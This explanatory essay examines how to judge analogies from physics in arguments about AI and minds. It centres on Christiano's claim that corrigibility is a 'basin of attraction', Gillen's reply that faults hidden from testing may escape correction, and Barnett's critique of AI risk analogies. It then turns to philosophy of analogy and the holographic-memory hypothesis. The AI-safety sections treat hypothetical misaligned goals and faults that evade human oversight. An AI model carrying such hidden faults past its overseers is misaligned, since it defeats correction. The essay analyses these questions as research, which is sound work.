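# How to judge analogies from physics in arguments about AI minds

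## What it means to argue from physics to a mind

An argument from physics to a mind starts from something known about a physical system, such as a magnet or a chain reaction, and concludes that a brain or an AI system has a matching feature. Philosophers call this an analogical argument. Two systems are alike in some known respects and one has a further feature, so the other plausibly has it too. Scientists have reasoned about brains this way for decades. Many arguments about alignment, meaning whether an AI system will have the goals and behaviour its makers intend, now take this form.

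Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) contains a short argument from physics to a mind. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people to find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Pessimists fear that any small error in a system's goals will persist or grow as the system helps to build its successors. Christiano answers that a corrigible system with a slightly wrong idea of what its overseer wants can still work out that the overseer would like that idea to improve, so it will build successors whose goals are closer to what the overseer wants. On this view, corrigibility is a "broad basin of attraction", and the systems are like people walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, from which they could fall at any moment.

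The phrase "basin of attraction" comes from the physics and mathematics of moving systems. An example is a ball on a curved surface, in a liquid so thick that the ball's speed depends only on the slope under it. Near the bottom of a valley, its distance x from the lowest point follows dx/dt = −kx, where k is a positive constant, so the distance shrinks from its starting value x₀ as x₀e^(−kt). Near the top of a ridge the sign is reversed, so the distance from the top grows as x₀e^(kt), and a ball placed even slightly off the top rolls away. The basin of attraction of a valley's lowest point is the set of starting points from which the ball ends up there.

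The philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogical arguments in a table with one column for each system, a format that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) also follows. The system an argument reasons from is its source, and the system it reasons about is its target. Christiano's argument looks like this:

| | Source: a ball in a valley | Target: a line of AI systems |
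|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | The ball can be some distance from the lowest point | A system can be somewhat wrong about what its overseer wants |
| | The slope pushes the ball back towards the lowest point | The overseer, and a corrigible system, prefer that the error shrink |
| Transferred conclusion | From anywhere in the basin, the ball ends at the lowest point | From any start that is close enough, later systems come to share the overseer's preferences |

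John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities in such a table the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. His third term, the neutral analogy, covers features of the source that nobody has yet checked in the target, and the transferred conclusion is always drawn from these.

### Language models and their weights

The target in most current alignment arguments is a language model or something built on one. A language model is a neural network, a very large arithmetical formula that takes in text and gives a probability for each piece of text that might come next. The formula's adjustable numbers are called weights. During training, a program runs a passage through the network, compares the prediction with the word that actually followed, and shifts every weight slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. The weights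 come to hold what the model has learned without a programmer writing it there. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the later rounds, in which developers train the model to answer questions and then to act in the world, mainly on programming and office work.

The picture of a ball rolling down into a ravine is nearly literal for training, because the height is a number that the program computes, the error of the predictions. Nobody has defined a height for corrigibility, and Christiano calls the account "not at all formal". Distance is also a problem, because a ball near the lowest point needs only a small push, but a model that behaves almost as its makers want might need a large change to its weights to behave exactly so. A small change to the weights might also alter its behaviour a great deal. Christiano grants part of this. He says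 that some small changes to a possible mind would undoubtedly lead to a fall, and that the designer's task is to keep the likely successors in the region that resembles a ravine.

### Across the table and down the columns

Hesse called the likeness between two items in the same row a horizontal relation and the connection between items in the same column a vertical one. Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets shows why both matter. Reid noted that the planets, like the Earth, go round the sun and are lit by it, that several have moons, and that all turn on an axis. He concluded that they might well have inhabitants. These likenesses are horizontal relations, but Reid's conclusion also depends on a vertical relation in the Earth's column, from moons and rotation to living things, which the likenesses do not establish.

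In the valley, the vertical relation is plain, since the slope causes the return and the equation gives its speed. For AI systems, the corresponding relation would have to be that a preference for correction makes errors shrink. Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) disputes this link. Developers can correct only the faults they can detect and understand. Gillen argues that testing will soon clear those away and the process will then stall, leaving faults that appear only under later conditions, such as after the system has carried out large research projects, helped to redesign itself, or thought hard about its own aims. The system's willingness to help makes little difference, because it too is guessing how it will behave in conditions it has not met.

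Suppose a system's error is the sum of a visible part v and a hidden part h, and each round of correction halves v. Ten rounds leave less than a thousandth of v but all of h. The slope, by contrast, acts on a ball whether or not anyone has noticed that it is off centre. Gillen thinks h is large enough that this route is nearly certain to fail. Gillen reached that estimate by trying to list faults that tests would miss, and admits that this method could overstate the risk. The analogy depends on the size of h, which neither side has measured.

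The argument is a structural analogy, a comparison in which the same relations hold among the parts of two systems, whatever the parts are made of, so it doesn't matter that a valley looks nothing like a computer. Physicists often use such analogies. *Making expert processes visible* (2022), a study based on theorists' accounts of their own research, includes cases with much shared structure and little surface likeness, such as the use of electrostatics to understand the motion of galaxies. It also includes the reverse, an optical system that resembled a familiar one but whose mathematics proved too hard for the familiar methods.

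A comparison is a formal analogy when the two systems obey equations of the same mathematical form. Ohm's law for a wire, Δv = iR, has the same form as Poiseuille's law for an ideal fluid in a pipe, Δp = V̇k. Voltage difference corresponds to pressure difference, electric current to rate of flow, and R to k. In a physical analogy, the matching terms must also stand for physically similar things, as when the water pressure on a scale model of a hull corresponds to the water pressure on the ship. The boundary is not sharp, and *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (2018) raises the difficulty of deciding what counts as similar. Christiano's ravine analogy is structural but not formal, because there is an equation for the ball but none for the AI systems.

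### Suggesting, supporting and explaining

An analogy can suggest a hypothesis, support one, or explain a finding. People easily assume that an analogy that succeeds in suggesting a hypothesis also succeeds in the other two uses, and the history of physics has good examples of why they should not.

In the early 1960s particle physicists borrowed the idea of spontaneous symmetry breaking from models of superconductors. In spontaneous symmetry breaking, a system's lowest-energy state has less symmetry than the laws governing it. The borrowing led to the Higgs model, and experimenters eventually found the Higgs boson. *The Higgs mechanism and superconductivity* (Fraser and Koberinski, 2016) re-examines the analogies between the two cases. Fraser summarizes the result as showing that the analogies are formal and that no physical analogies accompany them. Fraser and Koberinski offer the case as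 an illustration of how a purely formal analogy can still guide discovery. But superconductors play no part in the Higgs model's explanation of particle masses, which relies on what the Higgs field does, or in the evidence for the model, which comes from particle collisions. James Clerk Maxwell's work is a similar case. *Analogies in theoretical physics* (2010) describes the mechanical model of electromagnetism that he built from fluid vortices and friction rollers in elastic cells. Physicists kept his equations but dropped the mechanical model.

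Other suggestions kept researchers busy and then failed. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms gave off light as tuning forks give off sound, so they spent years searching the elements' spectral lines for the frequency patterns of a harmonic oscillator. Quantum theory then explained the lines in an entirely different way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Nancy Stepan, adds the worse possibility that an analogy can become so entrenched that researchers construct data to conform to it.

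An analogy can suggest a hypothesis without supporting it. It succeeds as a suggestion once somebody has a hypothesis worth testing. The tests are done on the target, and they would give the same results whatever had prompted the hypothesis.

Analogies from physics differ greatly in how strongly they support their conclusions. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the equations for twisting solids match those for ideal fluid flow. Both sets of equations are known beforehand, so within the idealisation the inference is as good as a calculation. Joseph Priestley's argument in 1769 was weaker. A hollow charged sphere has no electrical influence inside it, just as a hollow shell of uniform density has no gravitational force inside it. Since gravity follows an inverse-square law, Priestley suggested that electrical force does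 too. His analogy gave physicists a reason to take the idea seriously, but not yet to regard it as established.

Probability theory shows why most analogies don't confirm a hypothesis. On the Bayesian account, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, given background knowledge K, if Pr(H | E and K) is greater than Pr(H | K). An analogy usually rearranges facts that everyone already had, so E is part of K, the two probabilities are equal, and E confirms nothing. The analogy can still help to set the starting probability by showing that H deserves a proper test.

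Physicists can build fluid systems whose equations match those for black holes. The philosophers Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg argue that finding a counterpart of Hawking radiation in the fluid would be evidence for the radiation in black holes, where nobody can observe it. Crowther and colleagues object that nobody knows whether the shared equations describe black holes. *On the analogy between black holes and bathtub vortices* (2020) quotes a question from William Unruh, who proposed the comparison: if two regions have the same map, how similar are the territories? The inference is harder to justify in arguments about AI, because there is often no agreed description of the system the analogy is meant to explain.

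An explanation has to meet a different standard. The philosopher Daniela Bailer-Jones distinguishes analogies, which are judged by how similar the source and target are, from models, which are judged by how well they account for data about the thing itself. The image of a ravine might help someone grasp why a series of AI systems had improved, but to explain the improvement, one would have to identify what in their training, or in their makers' corrections, caused it.

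### Barnett's complaint and the replies

Matthew Barnett's *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024) objects to using comparisons in place of accounts of how AI works. Barnett lists ten comparisons from the debate on AI risk, including an alien species, an engineered virus and nuclear weapons, and argues that people constantly mistake them for arguments and often intend them as arguments. He thinks they establish almost nothing about how real AI systems work, yet give audiences the impression that someone has a specific and credible model.

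Barnett also objects to the way people choose analogies. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but attack its owner when grown. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. Writers who expect AI systems to end up with the wrong goals often cite human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care about other things. They could instead have cited the way a person learns within one lifetime. Barnett accepts that the chimpanzee illustrates how misaligned AI is possible, but denies that it shows misaligned AI is likely. A comparison can also be one case in a reference class used to estimate how often something happens, but then the author has to look for all the relevant cases, not only the convenient ones.

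People can also pick analogies from physics to suit their conclusions. Mechanics includes both valleys, where a ball that is pushed rolls back, and ridges, where it rolls away, and Christiano's text contains both. We have to choose between them based on facts about AI systems.

Some readers agreed with much of the post but drew the milder conclusion that analogies are weak evidence, which an explicit model or an uncontroversial reference class should outweigh. They also pointed out that people often arrive at a model by comparing analogies. David Manheim disagreed more strongly, arguing that nobody can examine the systems in dispute because they do not exist yet. Barnett had asked for detailed arguments about AI itself and described a future that seemed to him a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Manheim called this "reasoning by analogy with extra steps" and argued that, by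 using the word "straightforward", Barnett obscured a choice he had not defended.

As Manheim points out, an extrapolation has a source and a target like any other analogy, but some sources are better than others. Today's language models and their successors are likely to share much of the training process that produces their behaviour, and researchers can check the comparison again with each new model. A chimpanzee or a ball shares far less of that process.

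Chris Leong, another commenter, proposed presenting each analogy with a plausible rival and explaining why you prefer one. Gillen supplies a rival to the ravine, in which an engineer has to build a new kind of cargo ship and promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but can test it only on a lake. Lake tests will expose leaks and drag but cannot reproduce the storm, so the engineer needs a theory of what waves and salt water do to a hull. Comparing the ravine and the ship leaves a fairly definite disagreement about whether the faults that matter will show up while people can still correct them.

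### Analogies in law and policy

Analogies influence decisions whether or not they are good arguments. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (2023), a review for the Institute for Law & AI, catalogues 55 of them, from brain and black box to weapon and strategic asset. It describes five stages at which they have an effect: what inventors try to build, which effects scholars study, which issues reach regulators, how policymakers frame the options, and how legislatures and courts treat the technology. The effect is easy to exaggerate. Maas cites a 2011 study in which people who read crime described as a "beast" favoured policing and punishment, while those who read it described as a "virus" gave more weight to measures modelled on public health. Most of the second group still preferred law and order, though by a smaller majority.

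Maas holds that a metaphor cannot, in a sense, be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, and recommends asking what it highlights, what it hides and what the alternatives are. That seems fair when a metaphor only frames a subject. An argument that transfers a conclusion from one subject to another is more open to being proved wrong, as one of Maas's own examples shows. Artists who sued the makers of image generators for copyright infringement called the models sophisticated collage tools that hold compressed copies of the training pictures. Critics of the suit answered that the models store no such copies and resemble an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. Lawyers can argue at length over which metaphor fits better, but whether the weights contain copies of the pictures is a factual question that people can investigate by examining the models.

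## Tests for analogical arguments

Logicians can say exactly which deductions are valid, but nobody has found a rule that separates good analogical arguments from bad ones. Philosophers have instead proposed tests for particular faults. The simplest tests fail, but we can learn from how they fail.

### Counting and matching

The proportion of known properties that two things share depends on how the properties are divided up. This is a problem for the rule John Stuart Mill proposed in 1843, that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the chance that they agree in another is about 0.9. Suppose Mars matches the Earth in nine respects and differs in one, its atmosphere. Someone who lists the atmosphere's pressure, composition and temperature separately gets nine out of twelve, and the chance falls to 0.75 even though the facts about the planets are the same. The list is also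 not a random sample, because people who favour the conclusion look for likenesses and critics look for differences.

Some similarities also have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein compared "has the same colour as" among swans with "has the same length as" among line segments. Both relations follow the same rules. Every swan matches itself, if swan A matches B then B matches A, and if B also matches C then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect line segments of the same length to do so.

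The swans and segments share only relations, so they also show that shared structure alone doesn't make an analogy strong. According to the psychologist Dedre Gentner's systematicity principle, a feature is more likely to carry over if it belongs to a connected system of relations, especially one held together by causes or mathematical laws, than if it stands alone. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, presents this as a preference people show when they compare things, and describes a separate step in which they check the resulting inferences against what they know about the target. The principle is better as a description of how people compare things than as a measure of how good an argument is.

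The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to the systematicity principle. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so by analogy simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is freezing today but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. According to the principle, the argument is stronger for Mars today, because the cold and its relations to everything else also match. But cold hinders life, so the argument is actually stronger for ancient Mars. Counting matching relations doesn't show whether each one supports or weakens the conclusion.

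People are also less likely to think of an analogy with the same structure when it doesn't resemble the situation on the surface. Gentner describes a 2015 experiment in which participants had to invent a persuasive analogy for a situation that had the same structure as a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Seventy percent used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it did not.

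### Hesse's three conditions

In 1966 Mary Hesse set three conditions that an analogical argument in science must meet. Most objections to them come from Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on analogy and has a rival theory, and from John Norton, who distrusts all general theories of analogy.

Hesse's requirement of material analogy is that the two systems share an observable likeness that people could notice before they had a theory of either. For example, anyone can notice that sound and light both bounce, as echoes and reflections. This requirement excludes every analogy in pure mathematics and some very useful ones in physics, such as the one between gravity and electrostatic force, whose field laws have the same form apart from a sign. Norton adds that one of Hesse's own examples, the likeness between pitch and colour, depends on theory. Comparing them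 as quantities requires a wave theory of both sound and light.

The causal condition requires the known similarities to be causally related, in the source, to the feature that the argument transfers. This rules out the swan argument, since the logical properties of "same colour" don't make swans flock. But it also rules out a famous argument from 1749, in which Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its sulphurous smell. Metal points attract the fluid, so he thought they would probably attract lightning too. He proposed an experiment to test whether they did. He knew that the twelve properties went together with the thirteenth, but he knew of no cause that linked them.

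Norton objects that causal requirements also accept some bad analogies. Sound needs a medium, and nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light waves need one too, which they called the ether. The analogy started from a real causal relation between sound and its medium, but physicists largely abandoned the ether after Einstein introduced relativity.

Hesse's last condition is that nobody has shown the target to lack an essential property or causal relation of the source. Her example is the theory of heat conduction, which physicists developed by comparing heat to a fluid whose amount stays the same as it flows. Hesse held that the analogy became unacceptable when Joule and others showed that heat can turn into work. But whether that difference matters depends on the conclusion. An engineer working out the temperature along a metal bar can still treat heat as a conserved fluid, because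 nothing in the bar turns it into work. The same assumption would give wrong results for a steam engine, which does turn heat into work. Bartha objects that Hesse applied the condition to a pair of systems, when what counts as essential varies from one argument about them to the next.

### Bartha's two conditions

In *By Parallel Reasoning*, Bartha (2009) proposed two conditions for a good analogical argument. The first is prior association, which means the argument must set out a clear connection, within the source, between the known similarities and the transferred conclusion. This connection can be a cause, a proof or a strong correlation, so Franklin's argument can meet this condition. The second is potential for generalization, which means there is no compelling reason to deny that the same connection could hold in the target. A critical disanalogy, which is a difference that removes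 something the prior association depends on, would be such a reason.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, works through an example from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. Someone guesses that, of all boxes whose edges have a given total length, the cube has the largest volume. The prior association is the proof for rectangles. If the sides x and y add to a constant c, the area is x(c − x), which calculus shows is greatest when x = c/2. With c = 10, for example, a 5 by 5 square has an area of 25 and a 4 by 6 rectangle has an area of 24.

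The proof uses a formula for area, a fixed sum of the sides and a theorem about finding a maximum. Each has a counterpart for boxes, so it is worth trying to prove the guess that a cube has the largest volume for a fixed sum of length, width and height. The guess is true. For example, if the three add up to 12, a cube has a volume of 64, while a box measuring 3 by 4 by 5 has a volume of 60. The proof does not depend on any of the many ways in which rectangles and boxes differ.

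The general procedure is to list the critical factors, which are the features of the source that the prior association uses. An argument passes if at least one critical factor has a known counterpart in the target and no critical factor is known to lack one. Bartha calls the conclusion of a passing argument prima facie plausible, meaning that it is a serious possibility worth investigating, but he assigns it no probability.

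In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann was testing compounds against spasms when he noticed that one of them, the future painkiller meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, as only morphine had done before. This similarity to morphine was a good reason to test whether meperidine also relieved pain, but the evidence that it did came from tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people.

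Bartha appeals to symmetry to justify giving the conclusion this limited support. If you had known as little about the source as you now know about the target, you would have been wrong to dismiss the conclusion for the source, since it turned out to be true. The target looks the same in every respect you know to matter, so you shouldn't dismiss the conclusion for the target either.

Ignorance makes the test easier to pass, because people who understand a target poorly will know of few critical disanalogies. Textbooks, by contrast, treat ignorance of either system as a weakness in the argument, and Mill appears to have rejected Reid's argument about inhabited planets for that reason. Bartha acknowledges the worry that his model may be too vague or too permissive. That worry is serious when the target is an AI system that nobody has built yet.

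The test can still show where a disagreement lies. Christiano's ravine comparison has a clear prior association, and the hidden faults Gillen raises would be a critical disanalogy.

### Wires and pipes

In both Ohm's law for a wire and Poiseuille's law for a pipe, the flow is proportional to the voltage or pressure difference that drives it. Poiseuille's law assumes that the fluid has constant viscosity and flows smoothly. An electrician who knew all about wires could draw many conclusions about pipes from this similarity, some much better than others.

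If you join two identical wires end to end, the resistance doubles, because the same current passes through both and the voltage differences needed to drive it through each wire add up. An electrician can correctly infer that two identical pipes joined end to end need twice the pressure difference for the same flow. The argument about wires uses only two features, and pipes have both. The flow is proportional to the difference that drives it, and whatever enters one end comes out of the other.

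Now the electrician doubles the radius. A steady current spreads evenly over a wire's cross-section, so a wire with twice the radius has four times the area and carries four times the current. Its resistance is R = ρL/(πr²), where L is the length, r the radius and ρ the resistivity of the metal, so doubling the radius of an 8-ohm wire reduces its resistance to 2 ohms. The electrician therefore expects a pipe's resistance to fall from 8 units to 2, but it falls to 0.5.

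Fluid sticks to the wall of a pipe and moves fastest along the middle. At a distance s from the centre of a pipe of radius r, its speed is proportional to r² − s², and its average speed over the cross-section is proportional to r². Doubling the radius makes both the area and the average speed four times as large, so sixteen times as much fluid flows. The constant in Poiseuille's law is k = 8μL/(πr⁴), where μ is the viscosity and L is the length of the pipe.

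The argument about radius, unlike the one about joining ends, depends on the current spreading evenly through the wire, and flow in a pipe has no counterpart to this. The electrician could not have learned this from the shared form of the laws, Δv = iR and Δp = V̇k, because the effect of the radius is included in R and k.

### Norton's local facts

A fact about how fluid moves in a pipe settled the question about the radius. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, a draft of which he posted in 2018, John Norton argues that no general rule justifies good analogical arguments. He thinks each one depends on a "fact of analogy", a particular fact that, like the one about fluid, covers both systems.

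In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon. They grew and then joined the advancing sunlit area, just as mountain tops on Earth catch the sun before the plains do. The fact of analogy here is that the patterns in both places are shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. Given that fact, Galileo needed only geometry to calculate that the highest lunar mountains are about four miles high. He didn't need the comparison with Earth, since the same effect appears elsewhere. Norton gives the example of a head turning towards a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up before the rest of it.

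Engineers treat their own analogies as Norton recommends. The Reynolds analogy holds that a fluid moving through a tube loses momentum and heat to the wall by the same process. Its modern form is f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St, the Stanton number, measures heat transfer. Friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer, so the equation could save a lot of work. To test it, engineers measured both quantities. They found that it was a rather poor approximation for gases in turbulent flow and failed for liquids and for any fluid in smooth flow.

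Norton considers Bartha's theory the best developed in the philosophical literature but thinks it is heading in the wrong direction. Every list of conditions leaves something to intuitive judgment, and the conditions theorists add to deal with that leave gaps of their own.

Bartha agrees that no universal rule exists and denies that he was offering one. He replies that Norton's theory works only when the fact of analogy has independent support, as Galileo's had from optics. The nineteenth-century physicists who compared atoms to tuning forks hoped to find out whether atoms vibrate like tuning forks, but had no independent evidence that they do. Their inference was therefore unwarranted on Norton's account. Yet many people at the time thought it plausible, and physicists knew how to test it by looking for whole-number ratios between the frequencies of the light that atoms emit. Bartha concludes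 that reasoners often reach a fact covering both systems only at the end of their reasoning. At the start, they can only ask whether anything already rules such a fact out.

In arguments about brains or language models, usually nobody has established a fact that covers both the physical system and the mind. Without such a fact, the analogy supports no conclusion by Norton's standard, but it justifies an investigation by Bartha's. Neither standard justifies confidence in the conclusion before it has been investigated.

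### Purely formal analogies

Hesse and Bartha both denied that a resemblance between equations could make a hypothesis in physics plausible if the resemblance had no known physical basis. The philosopher Mark Steiner called such resemblances "Pythagorean" and argued that they played a major role in early twentieth-century physics.

One of Steiner's examples is how Schrödinger guessed the form of a relativistic wave equation. The textbook version starts from the energy of a slow particle, E = p²/2m, where p is its momentum and m its mass. It replaces E with iħ∂/∂t, which takes a rate of change in time, and p with −iħ∇, which takes a rate of change in space. Applying the resulting formula to a wave function gives Schrödinger's ordinary equation. The same replacements in relativity's formula, E² = p²c² + m²c⁴, give a relativistic equation. According to Steiner, this was pure mathematical manipulation,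 and its success ought to puzzle us.

Bartha responds by breaking such examples into steps and showing that at least one step has a physical basis. This doesn't seem to work for Doreen Fraser's example, the renormalization group, which is a method for calculating how the description of a system changes as one looks at it on larger and larger scales. The method exploits the fact that, at certain temperatures, the atoms of a magnet or a fluid are correlated over such long distances that it hardly matters whether one takes single atoms or large blocks of them as the units. In the early 1970s, Kenneth Wilson and his collaborators drew on analogies with the physics of such materials to develop the method for particle physics. Fraser holds that these analogies were purely formal, since the matching terms have substantially different physical meanings, and has extended Bartha's model to say when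 using such analogies is justified.

Ideas had also travelled in the other direction. In *Analogies in theoretical physics*, the physicist Giovanni Jona-Lasinio recalls hearing about Leo Kadanoff's equations for materials at these temperatures from a colleague who had been to a summer school in 1966. The equations looked to him like a simplified version of those already used in quantum field theory, and in 1969 he and the colleague published an explanation of Kadanoff's results on that basis.

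Jona-Lasinio also gives the equations behind the analogy with superconductors that eventually led to the Higgs model. In a superconductor, the excitations that behave like electrons have energies E = ±√(ε² + φ²), where ε is the energy they would have in the ordinary metal and φ is an energy gap that comes with superconductivity. A relativistic particle has E = ±√(p² + m²), in units where the speed of light is 1. The gap φ appears in the first equation where the mass m appears in the second, and Yoichiro Nambu suggested that particles might acquire mass much as a superconductor acquires its gap.

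Much of the physics of superconductors did not carry over to the particle models. Physicists have one theory that describes how superconductors behave and a deeper one that explains this behaviour by what their electrons do. Fraser and Koberinski find that this distinction does not extend to the particle models, so a physicist who relied on the analogy to find a deeper theory of the Higgs field could be misled.

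Joshua Rosaler and Robert Harlander think something like this may have happened in particle physics. In *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory*, they point out that the atoms in a crystal have a definite spacing, and that the quantities describing the crystal at that scale are in a clear sense its fundamental ones. Particle physicists also put a smallest distance into their equations, to keep the results finite. If the quantities at that distance are fundamental too, the mass of the Higgs boson depends on a very delicate cancellation between large numbers. Many physicists thought this too great a coincidence and expected the Large Hadron Collider to find new particles that would explain it. It had found none by 2018, when Rosaler and Harlander were writing. They argue that the smallest distance may be only a device for calculation, which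 would leave no coincidence to explain. They also note that physicists had other reasons for the prediction, so the analogy was at most partly responsible for it.

Purely formal analogies have helped physicists find true theories. But philosophers mostly study the ones that became famous because they succeeded, so we can't tell from their examples how often formal analogies fail. In *Syntactically Recharacterizing Analogies, Assessing Theories of Assessing Analogies*, Azzouni (2022) gives a more practical reason for using them. Equations are hard to solve, so it makes sense for physicists to try the ones they already know how to solve.

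A formal analogy can support exact predictions when physicists know why two unlike systems obey the same mathematics. *Idealizations and Analogies* (Rodriguez 2021) discusses a fluid warming towards its critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. The difference between the liquid's density and its density at the critical point shrinks in proportion to |(T − T_c)/T_c|^β, where T is the temperature, T_c is the critical temperature and β is about 0.33. As a magnet with a single preferred axis warms towards its own critical temperature, its magnetization shrinks in the same way, with the same β. If the gap between T and T_c falls to an eighth of its size, both quantities fall by about half.

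The renormalization group explains why the fluid and the magnet have the same β. When forces are short-range, β depends only on the number of dimensions of space and on how many numbers it takes to specify the quantity that vanishes at the critical point. The fluid's density difference takes one number, and so does magnetization along an axis. Magnetization that can point in any direction takes three, and magnets of that kind have a different β. So anyone who wants to transfer β from one material to another knows which features to check.

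### Fluids that imitate black holes

Light cannot escape from inside a black hole, but Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes should give off faint radiation. In 1981 William Unruh showed that a fluid flowing faster than sound can trap sound waves in a similar way, and that the equations predict matching radiation in the form of sound.

Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg count experiments on such fluids as evidence about black holes. They can answer the Bayesian objection to analogies, because the experiments produce new evidence. It is still disputed whether this evidence bears on black holes.

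Suppose, using invented numbers, that a physicist thinks a certain approximation in Hawking's calculation has a 0.5 probability of being sound. For both fluids and black holes, the physicist expects to see the radiation with probability 0.9 if the approximation is sound and 0.3 if it isn't. Observing the radiation in a fluid raises the probability that the approximation is sound for fluids to 0.75. If the approximation must be sound for both systems or neither, the probability of radiation from black holes rises from 0.6 to 0.75. If its soundness for fluids is independent of its soundness for black holes, the probability stays at 0.6.

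In the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bartha discusses the doubt that Crowther and colleagues raised about the shared equations. Researchers who test drugs on animals start from many known similarities between animals and people, but physicists know of no such similarities between the fluid and a real black hole, only between the models of each. Dardashti and his co-authors can reply that their method is not an ordinary analogical argument and doesn't need known similarities between the two systems themselves.

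Rodriguez mentions a more promising suggestion that Hawking radiation might be universal in roughly the way β is, so what the system is made of would hardly matter. If physicists established this, a result in a fluid would be evidence about black holes. Until they do, its value as evidence depends on an assumption they cannot test in the fluid.

### Five questions

Between them, these tests and disputes suggest five questions to ask of any argument from physics to a mind:

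1. What corresponds to what?
2. What makes the conclusion follow in the source?
3. Does that fail in the target?
4. What checkable claim does the analogy add?
5. What does the physics still contribute once the target has its own theory?

The first three tests come from Hesse and Bartha. The last two are provisional additions with less support. An analogy might be valuable even if it adds nothing anyone can check, for instance by helping people see how two known facts fit together. It might also be useful long before its target has a theory of its own. The cases, from holograms to chain reactions, may count against both additions.

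The answers can also change over time, so each analogy needs two judgments, one based on what people knew when it was proposed and one based on what they know now. Bartha thinks the comparison of atoms with tuning forks was a viable argument until convincing evidence emerged that the frequencies did not form whole-number ratios. The earlier judgment is hard to make fairly because, as Azzouni admits, knowing which analogies succeeded far too strongly influences which ones seem plausible.

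The liquid-drop model of the atomic nucleus, one of Norton's examples, is a good test case for the questions. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used it in 1939 to explain how a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. The molecules of the drop correspond to the protons and neutrons, and surface tension corresponds to part of the energy that holds the nucleus together. A drop's surface energy is proportional to its area. A nucleus of A particles has a volume proportional to A, so its surface energy is proportional to A^(2/3). Its Z protons repel one another with an energy roughly proportional to Z²/A^(1/3). The ratio of repulsion to surface energy therefore grows as Z²/A, and above a certain value the slightest disturbance will break the drop apart.

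A nucleus differs from a liquid drop in obvious ways. Its protons and neutrons obey quantum mechanics, while the drop's molecules behave much like ordinary small objects. The physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf thought the analogy was probably "only very superficial". But the argument about splitting uses only the surface energy and the repulsion, and a nucleus has both.

Physicists could also check the model's predictions. The predicted limit of stability was a Z²/A of about 42.2. Uranium-238 has 92²/238, or about 35.6, close enough to the limit to explain why it is prone to splitting. But the predicted energies of excited nuclei were too far apart. The last question is harder to answer cleanly, because there is still no single theory of the nucleus that could make the drop model redundant. A philosopher of science whom Azzouni quotes counted more than thirty fundamentally different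 models of the nucleus, with assumptions that contradict one another.

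## The brain as a hologram

A hologram is a photographic record of the way two beams of light combine. In the 1960s several physicists and neuroscientists proposed that the brain stores memories in a similar way, to explain why animals can lose a large part of the brain's surface without losing particular memories. The comparison led to some good models of memory, but the most successful one doesn't involve waves.

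### How a hologram works

A light wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (how far it is through its cycle). Film responds only to brightness, which is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so an ordinary photograph loses the phase. Dennis Gabor invented holography in 1948 to record both, and the laser made it practical in the 1960s.

*Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (Willshaw, 1971) describes a simple arrangement in which a half-silvered mirror splits a laser beam in two. One half passes through a transparency of a circle to a photographic plate, while the other half, the reference beam, goes straight to the plate. If each wave has an amplitude of 1, they add up to 2 where they arrive in step, giving a brightness of 4, and cancel where they arrive half a cycle apart, giving a brightness of 0. The plate therefore records differences in phase as an interference pattern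 of light and dark. Both beams must keep to one frequency and a steady phase, or the pattern would shift during the exposure and blur away.

The experimenter develops the plate and prints it as a transparency, which is the hologram. The experimenter then puts the hologram where the plate was, removes the picture of the circle, and shines only the reference beam through the hologram. Someone looking through it sees the circle in its old position.

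The algebra is short. Let A and B be complex numbers that give the amplitude and phase of the two waves at one point on the plate. The brightness there is

|A + B|² = |A|² + |B|² + AB* + A*B,

where the star reverses the sign of the phase. If the hologram lets light through in proportion to this brightness, shining B through it multiplies each term by B. The third term becomes AB*B, or |B|²A. Since |B|² is nearly the same everywhere on the plate, this is the wave that came from the circle, only fainter. The other terms add unwanted light, but with a suitable layout it leaves in other directions.

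A and B are interchangeable in the formula, so shining A through the hologram reproduces B. The reference beam can be light scattered from a second object, and light from either object then produces an image of the other. An experimenter can also expose one plate to several pairs of objects in turn, but the images get less sharp with each pair.

In this layout every point of the picture sends light to every point of the plate, so each part of the plate holds information about the whole picture. If you break off a corner and shine the reference beam through it, you still see the whole circle, but with less detail.

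### Lashley's rats

The psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to run mazes and then removed parts of their cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. How badly they did afterwards depended on how much he removed, not where he removed it from. He inferred that all parts of the cortex play an equal role in memory. If each memory had its own place, a cut should have erased some memories and spared the rest.

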